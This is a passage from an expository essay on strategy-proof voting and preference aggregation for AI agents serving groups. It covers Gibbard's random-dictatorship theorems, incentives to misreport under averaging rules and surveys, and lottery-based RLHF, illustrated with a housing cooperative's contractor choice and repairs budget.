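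Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, states the version with unanimity and adds *anonymity*, the requirement that the rule treat all voters alike. The only rule left is the random dictatorship that gives every voter the same chance of being picked. For the cooperative, that is the draw from all 25 ballots.

Brandt and colleagues showed that if an agent's designer relaxes the requirement slightly, for example by occasionally letting a firm win when everyone ranks another firm above it, a strategy-proof rule must still be mostly random dictatorship. Suppose there are m options and a strategy-proof rule never gives such an inferior option a probability above (1 − ε)/m. The agent could then reproduce the rule by using a random dictatorship with probability at least ε and some other strategy-proof rule the rest of the time. With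 four firms and a limit of 1%, ε is 0.96, so the rule is at least 96% random dictatorship.

They also showed that, with at least three voters and three options, no strategy-proof rule can guarantee a probability above 2/m to a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats each of the others in a pairwise majority vote. Here m is the number of options, so the limit for four firms is 1/2. Drawing a pair at random reaches this limit, giving Arden, the committee's Condorcet winner, a probability of exactly 1/2.

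Gibbard's second corollary brings in the strength of preferences. Suppose the committee's values are now these:

| Member | Arden | Birch | Cole | Dunn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mina and Tom | 10 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Petra | 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

Random dictatorship with equal chances is worth 7 to Mina and Tom and 4 to Petra. Hiring Cole for certain would be worth 8 to Mina and Tom and 6 to Petra, so all three would prefer it. Gibbard proved that with at least three options, a strategy-proof rule that never selects an outcome when everyone would prefer another must be an outright dictatorship. Random dictatorship fails this condition because it uses only first choices. Full rankings would still not establish that all three prefer Cole, because the ballots could have been the same if Petra had valued Cole at 2, and she would then have preferred random dictatorship.

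The third corollary is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a rule never uses chance, every part of the mixture must pick the same winner for any given set of ballots, or the result would sometimes depend on chance. The rule is then either unilateral or duple. If three or more options can win, it is unilateral. A strategy-proof unilateral rule without chance always gives one person her favourite among the options that can win.

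### Drawing in proportion to scores

An agent could ask for scores instead of rankings and pick a firm at random, with each firm's chance proportional to its average score. This rule rewards exaggeration, although it looks like a natural way to act on distributional pluralism and seems to give everyone a reason to report their preferences accurately.

Suppose each of n members divides a total score of 1 among the firms, and member i gives firm x the score sᵢ(x). The agent hires x with probability

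p(x) = (1/n) · Σ sᵢ(x)

where the sum runs over all the members. A member with true values U(x) then has an expected utility of

(1/n) · Σ U(x) · sᵢ(x) + a term that depends only on the others' scores

where this sum runs over the firms. She controls only the first part, which is linear in her own scores. It is an average of her values, weighted by the scores she chooses, divided by n. A weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the largest value, so her best report gives her favourite firm a 1 and the others a 0.

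Lena, a member, values Cole at 0.5, Birch at 0.3, Arden at 0.2 and Dunn at 0. If she reports these numbers as her scores, her own term is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If she gives Cole 1 and the others 0, it rises to 0.50. Her gain is 0.12 divided by the number of members, which is 0.04 in a committee of three and about 0.005 in the full cooperative.

The gain is small in a large group, but it is certain. Lena doesn't have to know anything about the others, whereas Ruth's best report depended on what the others did when the agent added up scores and hired the firm with the highest total. If all 25 members follow Lena's reasoning, each gives a full score to one firm, and the agent is drawing a ballot at random, which is random dictatorship. The agent then learns nothing about anyone's second choice.

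Petra's misreport doesn't help her when each rank earns a fixed number of points. Suppose the agent takes rankings, awards the usual Borda points and draws a firm with probability proportional to its points. With honest ballots, the committee gives Arden 8 of the 18 points, Birch 7 and Cole 3. If Petra again moves Arden to the bottom, Arden falls to 6, Birch stays at 7, Cole rises to 4 and Dunn gets 1. Birch's chance is unchanged, and Petra has moved probability from Arden to two firms she likes less.

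Brandt and colleagues call this the randomized Borda rule and note that several authors rediscovered it, apparently unaware that Salvador Barberà had already studied it. The rule is equivalent to drawing two firms and one member at random and hiring whichever of the two that member prefers. It is strategy-proof because the members cannot choose how many points each place on the ballot is worth. It still violates unanimity, since Arden would get only half the points if all three members ranked it first.

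### Procedures other than rankings

Gibbard's 1977 theorem covers only rules that take rankings, so it doesn't directly apply to the score lottery or to a conversation with a language model that samples its replies at random. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends the result to any procedure in which finitely many people each choose from finitely many strategies, and each combination of strategies leads to a lottery over finitely many options. If every person has a dominant strategy, whatever her utilities, then the procedure restricted to suitably chosen dominant strategies is again a probability mixture of unilateral and duple ones.

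The score lottery is an example, at least if members score in whole percentage points, which keeps the number of possible reports finite. Each member's dominant strategy is to put all her points on her favourite. When all members do this, the procedure selects one of 25 dictatorships with equal probability.

The same applies to a conversation with a maximum length, because each member then has only finitely many plans for what to write. If each member always has a best way of talking to the model, whatever the others tell it, then members who talk that way get the equivalent of a draw among unilateral and duple procedures. If the model's choice isn't equivalent to such a draw, some members will sometimes have to guess what the others are telling the model to decide what to write.

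Asking about strength of preference can add new strategy-proof rules if unanimity isn't required. For example, the agent could ask only Ruth whether she wants Birch for certain or a coin toss between Cole and Arden, and act on her answer. She has no reason to lie, and her answer depends on how strongly she feels, which her ranking doesn't show. But if all 25 members wanted Cole most, the agent might still hire Arden or Birch. To satisfy unanimity, it would also have to let Ruth choose any firm for certain, and she would then always pick her favourite, however strongly she felt about the others.

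That example involves only one person's report. In unpublished work from 1980, Aanund Hylland proved the general result that only random dictatorships are both strategy-proof and unanimous when members report utilities. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007) gave a new proof in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, assuming that people notice a difference in utility only if it reaches some fixed minimum size. John Hegeman pointed out an error in one step, which interchanged two limits without justification. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) corrected that step with a different argument in an erratum with the same title.

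Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016), in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, replaced unanimity with a continuity condition, which requires, roughly, that small changes in the reported strengths change the lottery only slightly. Any rule that meets this condition and gives no one a reason to lie must use only the rankings. The question put to Ruth fails the condition because her answer switches from the toss to Birch as soon as she values Birch above 6.

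### Ties and shortlists

The 1977 theorem assumes that nobody is indifferent between two options, and Gibbard gave an example in which it fails without that assumption. One member is a dictator, and another, the "prime henchman", chooses among the firms that the dictator likes equally well. Nobody can gain by lying, but the rule is not a mixture of unilateral and duple rules, because the henchman's ballot counts only when the dictator's ballot leaves a tie. Gibbard did not think this weakened his conclusion. When no member is indifferent, any rule that gives nobody a reason to lie must still behave like one of these mixtures, which he considered "grossly defective" for making group decisions.

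*Random serial dictatorship* extends this idea to everyone. The agent puts the members in a random order, and each in turn strikes out all the remaining firms except the ones she likes best. It is strategy-proof, but it can waste opportunities that the rankings alone reveal. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, give an example that we can restate with our four firms:

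| Member | First | Next | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arden and Cole | Birch | Dunn | |
| 2 | Birch and Dunn | Arden | Cole | |
| 3 | Arden | Dunn | Birch | Cole |
| 4 | Birch | Cole | Arden | Dunn |

Random serial dictatorship gives Arden and Birch a 5/12 chance each and Cole and Dunn a 1/12 chance each. All four members would be better off with a coin toss between Arden and Birch, for any utilities consistent with these rankings. Member 1, for example, would have the same chance of getting one of her two favourites but would no longer risk getting Dunn.

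Brandl and colleagues proved that no other extension of random dictatorship solves this problem. With at least four people and four options, none can treat all people alike, treat all options alike, avoid this kind of waste, and be strategy-proof at once. This holds even if a lie counts as successful only when it benefits the liar under every utility scale that fits their ranking.

An agent might also leave the final choice to somebody else, for example by giving the board a shortlist. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility*, studied rules that select a set of options, from which a later step picks one. They assumed that members judge a shortlist by the expected utility of the final choice. If members can hold their own beliefs about which shortlisted firm is more likely to win, the only unanimous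 and strategy-proof rules are again random dictatorships, and the shortlist always contains a single firm.

If everyone believes all shortlisted firms have equal chances, the agent can also draw two members and shortlist both their favourites. With four or more options, every unanimous and strategy-proof rule is a lottery over such pairs, where a pair may include the same member twice. A larger class of rules exists only with exactly three options and at least four members. The shortlist changes little for the cooperative, because if the board does pick from it with equal chances, each firm's overall probability is the same as under some random dictatorship.

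### Weaker guarantees

The remaining option is to require less than full strategy-proofness. Under Gibbard's definition, a rule fails if a lie would benefit the liar on even one utility scale that fits their true ranking. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024) uses a weaker definition, under which a rule fails only if the lie would benefit the liar on every such scale. If members have strict rankings, many more rules pass this test. For example, the agent can count first choices, raise each firm's total to some fixed power and draw a firm with probability proportional to the result. With a high enough power, this rule comes arbitrarily close to hiring the firm with the most first choices.

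This guarantee can offer little protection, as the cooperative's vote shows. With 10, 9, 4 and 2 first choices and a power of 20, Arden gets the job with a probability of about 89% and Birch with nearly 11%. Cole's chance is about one in a hundred million. On Ruth's scale, an honest ballot for Cole is worth about 2.5. If she votes for Birch, Arden and Birch tie, and the draw is worth 4.5. The rule still counts as weakly strategy-proof, because a person with Ruth's ranking who cared about almost nothing except Cole would be slightly worse off voting for Birch, which lowers Cole's tiny chance. An agent that relied on this guarantee would be assuming that its members have preferences like that person's.

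McLennan (2007) relaxed the definition differently, by assuming that a voter doesn't know the other ballots and treats them as independent draws from some distribution of preferences, as a voter in a large election might. A rule is weakly strategy-proof in his sense if no voter with such beliefs can raise her expected utility by lying. With at least three options and side conditions similar to those of Gibbard's corollary, random dictatorship is again the only such rule. So the theorem doesn't depend on voters knowing exactly how everyone else will vote.

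Lederer keeps Gibbard's standard but applies it only to some utility scales. One of his rules hires a firm for certain if all but at most k members rank it first, and otherwise draws a ballot at random. It is safe for every member who meets the condition

u(1) − u(2) ≥ k · (u(2) − u(m))

where u(1), u(2) and u(m) are her values for her first, second and last choices. Let k be 1, and suppose 23 of the cooperative's members rank Birch first, one ranks Dunn first and the last member ranks Cole first. If the last member is honest, the agent draws a ballot. If she switches to Birch, Birch has 24 supporters and gets the job for certain.

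Ruth would switch, because Birch is worth 7 to her and the draw is worth 6.84. Oskar has the same ranking but values Birch at 3, so he would report honestly, because the draw is worth 3.16 to him. The condition separates them correctly, because the gap between first and second choices is 3 for Ruth and 7 for Oskar, while the gap between second and last is 7 for Ruth and 3 for Oskar.

Another of Lederer's rules hires any firm that more than half of the members rank first. If no firm has a majority, it gives an equal chance to every firm that at least one member ranks first. This rule would also be safe for Oskar, but not for Ruth. No firm has a majority on the cooperative's actual ballots, so Dunn, with two supporters, would have the same 25% chance as Arden, with ten.

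These rules work for people who care much more about their first choice than about anything else. The agent would have to assume that its members are like this, since it cannot rely on what they report. Lederer also considers people who are almost indifferent between their top two choices. Suppose the guarantee must hold for members who value the four firms at 10, 9.9, 5 and 0, in any order, and the agent must never hire a firm that everyone ranks below another. His bound implies that no rule can guarantee a firm a chance of being hired more than five percentage points above its share of first choices. With ten supporters out of 25, Arden could be guaranteed at most a 45% chance, compared with the 40% it gets from drawing a ballot at random.

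## What higher stakes do to the incentive

Higher stakes have different effects on whether a lie can benefit the liar, how much it benefits them, and whether anyone tells it. The repairs budget shows this better than the choice of contractor, because we can measure gains in percentage points.

### Five households and an average

Suppose five households in one wing of the building have their own budget, and the agent uses the mean rule to set the share that goes to repairs. Their ideal shares are 10, 20, 50, 60 and 70. Each household is less satisfied the further the result lies from its ideal on either side, a pattern economists call *single-peaked* preferences. We also assume that a point too high is as bad as a point too low. If all five report honestly, the result is 42.

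The household that wants 70 can raise the result to 48 by reporting 100. In general, if a household's ideal is b and the other four reports add up to S, its best report is

5b − S

because the average then comes to exactly b. If this figure is above 100, the household should report 100, and if it is below 0, it should report 0. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, give the equivalent formula for groups of any size, including groups in which some votes weigh more than others. The table shows what each household could gain if the other four were honest.

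| Ideal | Best report | Result | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 40 | 2 |
| 20 | 0 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 90 | 50 | 8 |
| 60 | 100 | 50 | 8 |
| 70 | 100 | 48 | 6 |

The household that wants 10 gains least, because it has little room to exaggerate.

If all five households act strategically, their reports settle at 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100, and the result is 50. This is an *equilibrium*, meaning no household can gain by changing its report alone. The households reporting 0 or 100 cannot move the result any closer to their ideals, and the one reporting 50 already has its ideal. Renault and Trannoy show that the mean rule has only one equilibrium result and how to find it. With five equal votes, it is the middle value of the five ideals and the numbers 20, 40, 60 and 80, which divide the scale into five equal parts. Here the nine numbers are 10, 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 60, 70 and 80, so the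 result is 50. It would stay at 50 even if the neighbours talked beforehand, because no group of them could change their reports together in a way that benefits every member.

The exaggerations in this example partly cancel out. If only the top two households exaggerate, there is no such offset, and the result is 56. The households that want 10 and 20 are then 14 points worse off than if everyone had been honest, partly because they told the truth themselves. The household that wants 50 goes from 8 points below its ideal to 6 points above it.

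In a larger group each lie moves the average less, but the total distortion can still be large. Suppose 70 out of 100 households want a share of 70 and the other 30 want 0. The honest average is 49. If the 70 households all report 100, the result is 70, which is what they want. Each of them moves the average by only 0.3 points, but together they move it by 21. Renault and Trannoy calculate that in a large population the equilibrium result differs from the honest average by at most about 21 points on a scale of 100, so this example is close to the worst case.

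They also describe a real system that works like the mean rule. French firms had to pay a training tax but could choose which schools and training programmes received it, so the overall split was an average of the firms' choices, weighted by how much each paid. Firms typically gave everything to one institution, as the theory predicts. But this was especially true of small firms, which may not have bothered to divide a small sum.

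The best reports in the table don't depend on how much a household cares about the budget. The household that wants 70 should report 100 whether each point is worth 1 euro or 1,000 euros to it. The value of the lie, however, rises from 6 euros to 6,000.

### Any influence at all

Economists have developed the same reasoning for surveys. Governments use surveys to find out, for example, how much people would pay to protect a lake. Many economists dismissed the answers as meaningless or dishonest, and Richard Carson, Theodore Groves and Mark Machina responded in a workshop paper printed in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000). They call a survey question *consequential* if the person answering cares what an agency does and believes the answer might influence it. They call any other question inconsequential.

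To see why this distinction matters, let q be the probability that a report has any influence. The person's expected utility is then

q · U(result of the report) + (1 − q) · U(what happens otherwise)

and only the first term depends on the report. If q is zero, every answer is equally good for the person who gives it, and economic theory predicts nothing about what she will say. In particular, it doesn't predict that she will be honest. If q is above zero, her best answer is whichever one leads to the best result, and this is the same answer whether q is 1% or 100%. We can call this the threshold view, because the incentive depends only on whether the influence is above zero.

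Carson, Groves and Machina note that the size of the possible gain or loss generally doesn't change the incentives, as long as the outcomes differ, but that it can affect whether people take part at all. In the cooperative, members who care only a little about the budget might ignore the agent's question. The agent would then average only the reports of members who care a lot, and they may want something quite different.

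Whether a question is consequential depends on what people believe about it, so an agent cannot make it inconsequential just by announcing that the answers are for information only. Members who expect the board to look at the figures will still have a reason to choose them with care. People may also decide that a question is inconsequential, for instance if it gives few details or includes an implausible price.

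Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004) extend the argument to advisory surveys in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*. They start with a binding yes-or-no vote on a public project, decided by majority, in which everybody has to pay if the project goes ahead. Honest voting is best, as it is in any majority vote between two options. It remains best if the vote is only advisory, provided that more support never makes the project less likely, and even if the decision-maker may ignore the vote or only a random sample can take part. Such a survey therefore gives people the same incentive to answer honestly as a binding vote.

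A case from Rhode Island supports this, at least for yes-or-no questions. Carson and Groves (2010) report in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions* that policymakers there first used a survey about a water supply project and later held a binding referendum on it. At a price of 250 dollars, 48% supported the project in the survey and 46% in the referendum, a difference well within the range of chance.

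This helps the cooperative's agent on yes-or-no questions but hurts it on the budget. If the agent asks whether to repaint the stairwell, members have no reason to lie, even if the board will probably overrule them. But under the mean rule for the budget, the household that wants 70 should report 100 even if there is only a 1% chance the agent will use the reports.

### Answers that affect a second decision

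The argument fails if a report also influences something else, because the second term in the formula then depends on the report too. The best answer then depends on both effects and may no longer be the honest answer to the question on the ballot.

Carson and colleagues give the example of a vote on school funding. If voters reject the proposed budget, the school district can propose a smaller one that is still above the current level. A voter who prefers the first proposal to the current budget, but would like the smaller increase best, may get a better result by voting no.

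Surveys about donations create the opposite temptation. A charity is more likely to start a fundraising drive for a project if enough people say they would give money to it. Saying yes doesn't oblige anyone to donate, and once the drive begins, each person can leave the paying to others. Carson and Groves therefore expect such surveys to overstate what the project is worth to people and actual donations to understate it. They object to the common practice of using the gap between the two to measure the error in hypothetical answers, because actual donations don't show the project's true value either.

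An agent that remembers what people tell it can easily create this kind of problem. Suppose the cooperative's agent asks members to vote yes or no on Arden's bid of 80,000 euros. If this were the only decision, everyone could safely vote honestly. But if members know that the agent will bargain harder after a narrow result, someone who would happily accept the bid has a reason to vote no.

### The ticket-stub vote

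Carson and colleagues tested these predictions at a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona, in April 2001. They recruited just over 400 visitors, paid each 10 dollars to attend a session, and had each group vote on a proposal. If more than half voted yes, everyone in the room would pay 10 dollars and receive a ticket stub from the 1996 baseball game in which Cal Ripken Jr. broke the world record for consecutive games played. Otherwise, nobody would pay or get a stub. The stubs were hard to find elsewhere, and only one participant had ever seen one, so the vote was in effect the only way to get one.

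In some sessions, a ten-sided die determined whether a successful vote would count. In others, the vote was hypothetical. Two further groups faced a deliberate temptation, because the die determined only whether they had to pay for the stub or got it for free.

| What happened if the vote passed | Voters | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone paid and got a stub | 96 | 45.8% |
| 80% chance of the same, otherwise nothing | 46 | 41.3% |
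| 50% chance of the same, otherwise nothing | 52 | 48.1% |
| 20% chance of the same, otherwise nothing | 50 | 44.0% |
| Nothing, because the vote was hypothetical | 58 | 60.3% |
| A stub for everyone, with an 80% chance of having to pay | 55 | 58.2% |
| A stub for everyone, with a 20% chance of having to pay | 49 | 71.4% |

Support did not differ significantly between the first four groups (p = 0.92), but it was 15 points higher in the hypothetical vote than in those groups combined (p = 0.04). People therefore answered differently when nothing depended on their answer, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that people always tell the truth in surveys. Answers in the hypothetical vote also showed more unexplained variation after controlling for age, income and whether respondents were dealers.

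The two groups that might get a free stub voted yes even more often. A person who values the stub at 5 dollars should reject it at a price of 10. But if she has only a 20% chance of paying, the expected price is 2 dollars and she should vote yes. At an 80% chance, the expected price is 8 dollars and she should vote no, while someone who values the stub at 9 dollars should vote yes. This would explain why support was higher when payment was less likely, although the evidence for that difference is weaker (p = 0.08 in a one-sided test).

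These groups show that people respond to incentives, but not that they are willing to deceive anyone. The experimenters had explained the free stub openly, and a person who voted yes was accepting a good offer. A household that reports 100 when it wants 70 states something false, which may feel quite different.

The flat result for the first four groups is also limited because most of them had only about 50 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of ten points. In addition, the lowest positive chance was one in five, far more influence than most surveys appear to offer. In *Truth in Consequentiality*, Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) ran a field experiment in which choices ranged from financially binding to having no direct financial consequences. They concluded that surveys can get truthful answers if people believe they have "more than a weak chance of influencing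 policy", whereas a strict threshold view implies that a weak chance should be enough.

In *Consequentiality* (2014), a later version of the ticket-stub study, Carson, Groves and List drop the assumption that people maximise expected utility and still find the results consistent with their theory. They argue that the results cast doubt on many experiments that used inconsequential questions to judge how well surveys work.

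### Descriptions that somebody acts on

The hypothetical vote matters for chatbots as well as for surveys. If nothing depends on what people report, they have no strategic reason to lie or to be accurate, so other motives can influence their answers. Carson and Groves suggest, for example, that participants in an experiment may give high answers hoping the researchers will invite them to later rounds with real money.

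Often, though, a description affects a decision. Suppose the cooperative's agent only writes a summary for the board, reporting that members on average want 42% of the budget to go to repairs. If the board usually adopts that figure, households have the same reasons to exaggerate as when the agent set the budget itself. The same could happen with a model that expresses each opinion on car-free streets in proportion to the share of the city's residents who hold it. Residents have nothing to gain by misreporting their views if only a curious visitor reads the model's answers, but they may if a city planner reads them before drawing up a proposal.

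Morgan and Stocken (2008), in *Information Aggregation in Polls*, model a policymaker who polls constituents with differing information and ideologies, then sets policy. Honest answers from everybody can be an equilibrium if the sample is small, but not if it is large. A likely reason is that each person wants to move the policy only a little in their own direction. One false answer in a small poll can move it further than they want, but in a large poll its effect is too small for that to be a risk.

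In some equilibria, centrist constituents answer truthfully and extremist ones do not, but the policymaker can still learn everything the constituents know from a large poll by interpreting the answers accordingly. Somebody who takes the answers at face value gets a biased estimate and the wrong margin of error. A model that learns to reproduce the distribution of answers in a poll would reproduce the distortion too.

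Model developers face this problem when they collect feedback for RLHF. Raters only say which of two outputs they prefer, but the developer will use their choices to shape a model that may answer millions of questions. A rater who knows this and cares how the model behaves has a stake in what they report.

Old survey data can offer some protection against misreporting. People who responded before anyone thought of giving their answers to an AI agent had no reason to mislead the agent, though they may have wanted to influence whoever ran the survey. But their answers become outdated, and new answers lack this protection once people know that agents rely on such data.

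### Weighing the gain against the cost

The threshold view leaves out the trouble of lying. Birrell and Pass (2011) argue in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting* that people often pass up a very small gain because it may not outweigh the psychological discomfort of lying or the effort of working out an effective lie. A cautious person who doesn't know what others will report may also decide that a small expected gain isn't worth the risk.

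We can add these costs to the budget example. Let s be the value of one percentage point in euros, g the number of points that a lie gains, q the probability that the agent uses the reports, and c the total cost of lying in euros, including effort, information and discomfort. A misreport pays if

q · s · g > c

Suppose lying costs every household 12 euros and the agent always uses the reports. The household that wants 70 gains six points by reporting 100. If each point is worth 1 euro, it gains 6 euros and does better to be honest. If each point is worth 3 euros, it gains 18 euros and does better to lie. But if the agent had only a 50% chance of using the reports, the expected gain would fall from 18 to 9 euros, and the household would again do better to be honest. On the threshold view, halving the chance would make no difference.

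Among the other households, if their neighbours are honest, those that want 50 and 60 start to gain from lying once a point is worth more than 1.50 euros, and the one that wants 10 once a point is worth more than 6 euros. The breaking point is higher in a larger group. Ruth could move the full cooperative's average by only 1.6 points, so she would not gain from lying until each point was worth more than 7.50 euros. In the group of 100 households, where each lie gained 0.3 points, the breaking point is 40 euros per point.

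Households also differ in how much they need to know to misreport successfully. The one that wants 70 needs to know very little, because reporting 100 is best as long as the result stays below 70. The one that wants 50 needs to know much more about what the others will report, because its best report is 90 if they are honest, 50 if they all exaggerate and 20 if only the top two do. If it reports 90 when the top two are exaggerating, the result is 64, which is further from 50 than the 56 it would have got by being honest.

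The cost c is not fixed. It can rise with the stakes, because higher stakes can make it worthwhile to spend more time finding out what the neighbours will report. Software could lower it, since any chatbot can work out 5b − S. Repetition could lower the cost per decision. If most of the 12 euros goes on working out how to misreport for the first time, a household that gains 6 euros from each decision recovers the cost after two decisions, and an agent may make dozens. A designer could also raise the cost, for example by charging for extreme reports.

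When stakes differ between households, the result shifts towards those with more to gain. If a point is worth 3 euros to the top two households, perhaps because they live under the leaking roof, and 1 euro to the rest, only the top two exaggerate. The agent receives the reports 10, 20, 50, 100 and 100, and the result is 56. It would receive the same reports if all households had the same stakes and the top two had fewer scruples. The agent therefore cannot tell whether the result favours the households that care most, which some people might find acceptable, or those with fewer scruples.

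The cost view and the threshold view differ only when lying would bring a gain too small to cover its cost. On both views, nobody gains by lying under a strategy-proof rule, however high the stakes, because g is never above zero. There is also nothing to gain if the report has no influence or the person doesn't care about the result. If people can manipulate the rule and the stakes rise far enough, the gain will exceed any fixed cost, so the two views give the same prediction.

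The ticket-stub experiment cannot settle that disagreement. In the first four groups, honest reporting was the best strategy at every level of influence, so under both views support should not change with the odds. A better test would use a manipulable rule, such as the mean rule, and vary the chance that the reports count. Vossler and colleagues' finding that a weak chance of influence may not be enough fits the cost view somewhat better, because people who expect to have almost no effect have little reason to think hard about their answer.

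### Small gains at high stakes

If small gains don't tempt people to lie, an agent may not need a rule under which lying never helps. Limiting how much a person can gain by lying may be enough. Birrell and Pass call a rule *ε-strategy-proof* if no misreport can raise a person's expected utility by more than ε. They measure utility on a scale from 0 to 1, so ε limits the gain to a fixed share of the difference between that person's best and worst outcomes.

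The mean rule gives such a guarantee if satisfaction falls by the same amount with every point of distance from the ideal. In a group of n, a person can then gain at most 1/n of the difference between their best and worst results by misreporting. This makes ε 0.2 for the five households and 0.01 for a group of 100.

The guarantee is less reassuring when the stakes are higher. If the difference between the best and worst results is worth 100 euros to a household, an ε of 0.01 limits the gain from lying to 1 euro, and a household with a lying cost of 12 euros will be honest. If the difference is worth a million euros, the same ε allows a gain of 10,000 euros, and the guarantee no longer protects the agent from misreporting. A strategy-proof rule doesn't have this weakness, because it allows no gain from lying at any stakes.

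The designer could try to offset higher stakes by choosing a rule with a smaller ε, but Birrell and Pass show a limit to this for votes on a fixed list of options. If ε shrinks faster than 1/n as the number of voters, n, grows, the only rules left are the mixtures of unilateral and duple rules from Gibbard's 1977 theorem.

Before that point, a smaller ε makes the result less faithful to the votes. Birrell and Pass add chance to an ordinary voting rule so that it may pick a losing option, but only one that could have won if a limited number of people had voted differently. With four options and an ε of 0.01, that limit is about 2,000 people. In a cooperative with 25 members, the rule could therefore hire any of the four firms.

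Their example is an election with 100 million voters, three candidates and an ε of 0.001. The winner is then always within 12,500 votes of the correct result, which they consider well within normal counting error. But a voter to whom the outcome is worth a million euros could still gain up to 1,000 euros by lying. To reduce that to 1 euro, ε would have to be one millionth, and by the same formula the winner could then be about 12 million votes from the correct result.

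## The view that a lottery should decide

One response to strategic misreporting is to let a lottery decide whose favourite option the agent carries out. Lying never helps under this rule, called random dictatorship, so the agent's designer doesn't have to worry about how large the gain from lying might become. Gibbard's theorem on rankings implies that no other rule removes the gain from lying if the agent must also respect unanimity.

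### The case for the lottery

The main advantage of a lottery is that principals lose nothing by reporting their preferences honestly, however high the stakes, so the agent doesn't need to know how much they care about the result or how scrupulous they are.

Each principal also has a fixed share of influence. In the cooperative, every member has a 4% chance of deciding, and the other 24 can't reduce that chance by changing their reports. If the agent always hired the firm with the most first choices, Dunn's two supporters would have no effect on the result, and the same could happen to them in every later vote. The lottery gives them a combined 8% chance of deciding each time.

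Nobody has to predict what the others will report either. The best report for the household that wanted 50% is always 50% under the lottery, whereas under the mean rule it depended on what its neighbours reported. A member who studies her neighbours, or uses a chatbot to work out her strategy, gains nothing over one who answers quickly. The agent could publish a running total of the reports without giving anyone a reason to change theirs.

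In the August 2026 version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues write that misreporting is not yet a major issue for chatbots, but they expect it to matter more as algorithms make more consequential decisions. Random dictatorship is their main example of a safe way to combine preferences.

### Building the lottery into one model

An agent that makes thousands of decisions can't ask someone about each one. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can achieve the same result on average as the obvious way to run the lottery, which is to train a separate model on each principal's preferences and draw one of the models.

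They start from a way to measure what a model does to people. The model repeatedly chooses between two actions, each described by a list of features, and a person's satisfaction with an action is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose the cooperative's agent chooses between two quotes for a repair, and the first is 200 euros cheaper but takes three days longer. If the model picks the first quote 80% of the time, that is 30 percentage points more often than a coin toss would. Compared with the coin toss, it saves 0.3 × 200 = 60 euros on average and loses 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 days. The average of these figures over all decisions is the model's *impact*:

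impact = average of (probability of first action − ½) × (features of first action − features of second)

The impact and a person's weights determine the model's average effect on that person. In this example, a member who would pay 100 euros to save a day loses the equivalent of 30 euros, because 0.9 days are worth 90 euros to her. A member who would pay 20 euros a day gains the equivalent of 42 euros. The same few impact numbers are enough to calculate the average effect on every member, however complicated the model is. They don't measure how widely results vary around that average.

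A person's ideal impact is the impact a model would have if it decided everything that person's way. The expected impact of a random dictatorship is the average of these ideals, weighted by each person's chance of being the dictator. The paper proves that a single model can produce this average because its responses can vary. If 60% of the members prefer the first quote, a model that picks it 60% of the time has the same average effect as letting a randomly drawn member decide. A single model may not be able to match the right percentage on every decision, but it only has to match the average effect on each feature. The match is exact except in extreme cases, such as when everyone agrees about everything. The model would then have to be completely certain, and models of this type can get arbitrarily close to certainty but never reach it.

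The August version required the designer to announce the members' chances before collecting any reports. A revised version drops this requirement, because honesty is best even for a member who doesn't know her own chance, as long as no report can affect it. The guarantee is only approximate if the list of features omits something people care about.

Developers may already be running something close to this lottery. According to the paper, pooled RLHF, which ignores who made each choice, produces a model with the same impact as a procedure that answers each question by drawing a rater at random and copying a choice that rater would make. This holds if questions come up as often in training as in use. The procedure becomes a random dictatorship if each rater's share of the choices is also the same on every question and raters never make mistakes. Real raters do make mistakes, and the paper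 shows that raters then benefit from exaggerating, which we discuss under the next view.

### The cost on four sets of preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues used four datasets of people's choices between pairs of options to estimate how much is lost by using the lottery. In the first, survey respondents each made about 400 choices between two patients who needed a kidney. In the second, 19 people with a stake in a food charity each made 45 choices about who should receive donations. In the third, 2,387 people chose between chatbot responses, and in the fourth, people answered trolley problems by choosing which of two groups to save.

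The benchmark is the model that would give people the highest total welfare, measured as an improvement over coin tosses. The table shows how much of this improvement a lottery with equal chances loses. It also shows the average gap between the shares of people on the majority and minority sides of a decision.

| Choices about | Average gap | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 66 points | 15.7% |
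| Chatbot responses | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

The lottery loses welfare because it sometimes follows the minority. Suppose everyone cares equally about every decision and people always split 83 to 17, a gap of 66 points. The lottery would then achieve 66% of the welfare that always following the majority would, a loss of 34%. The loss on kidney patients was less than half that, probably because people agreed more on the decisions that mattered most to them.

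The figure for trolley problems is the least reliable. Wojtowicz and colleagues' estimates correctly predicted 60% of a person's other choices in trolley problems, barely better than guessing, and 88% in choices about kidney patients. Such errors make people appear to disagree more than they do, so the true loss is probably smaller.

The benchmark also makes the alternative look better than it is. To reach the highest total welfare, an agent would have to know how strongly people feel, and if it asked them, they could gain by exaggerating. A cooperative that gave up the lottery might therefore recover only part of the lost welfare.

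The lottery spread welfare more evenly than pooled RLHF or the model with the highest total, at least when people were modeled as choosing with little noise. But on chatbot responses, some people did worse under all three than they would have under coin tosses. The four datasets can't show whether a lottery makes people more honest, because none of the people in them were reporting their preferences to a lottery.

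### Lost compromises and strong needs

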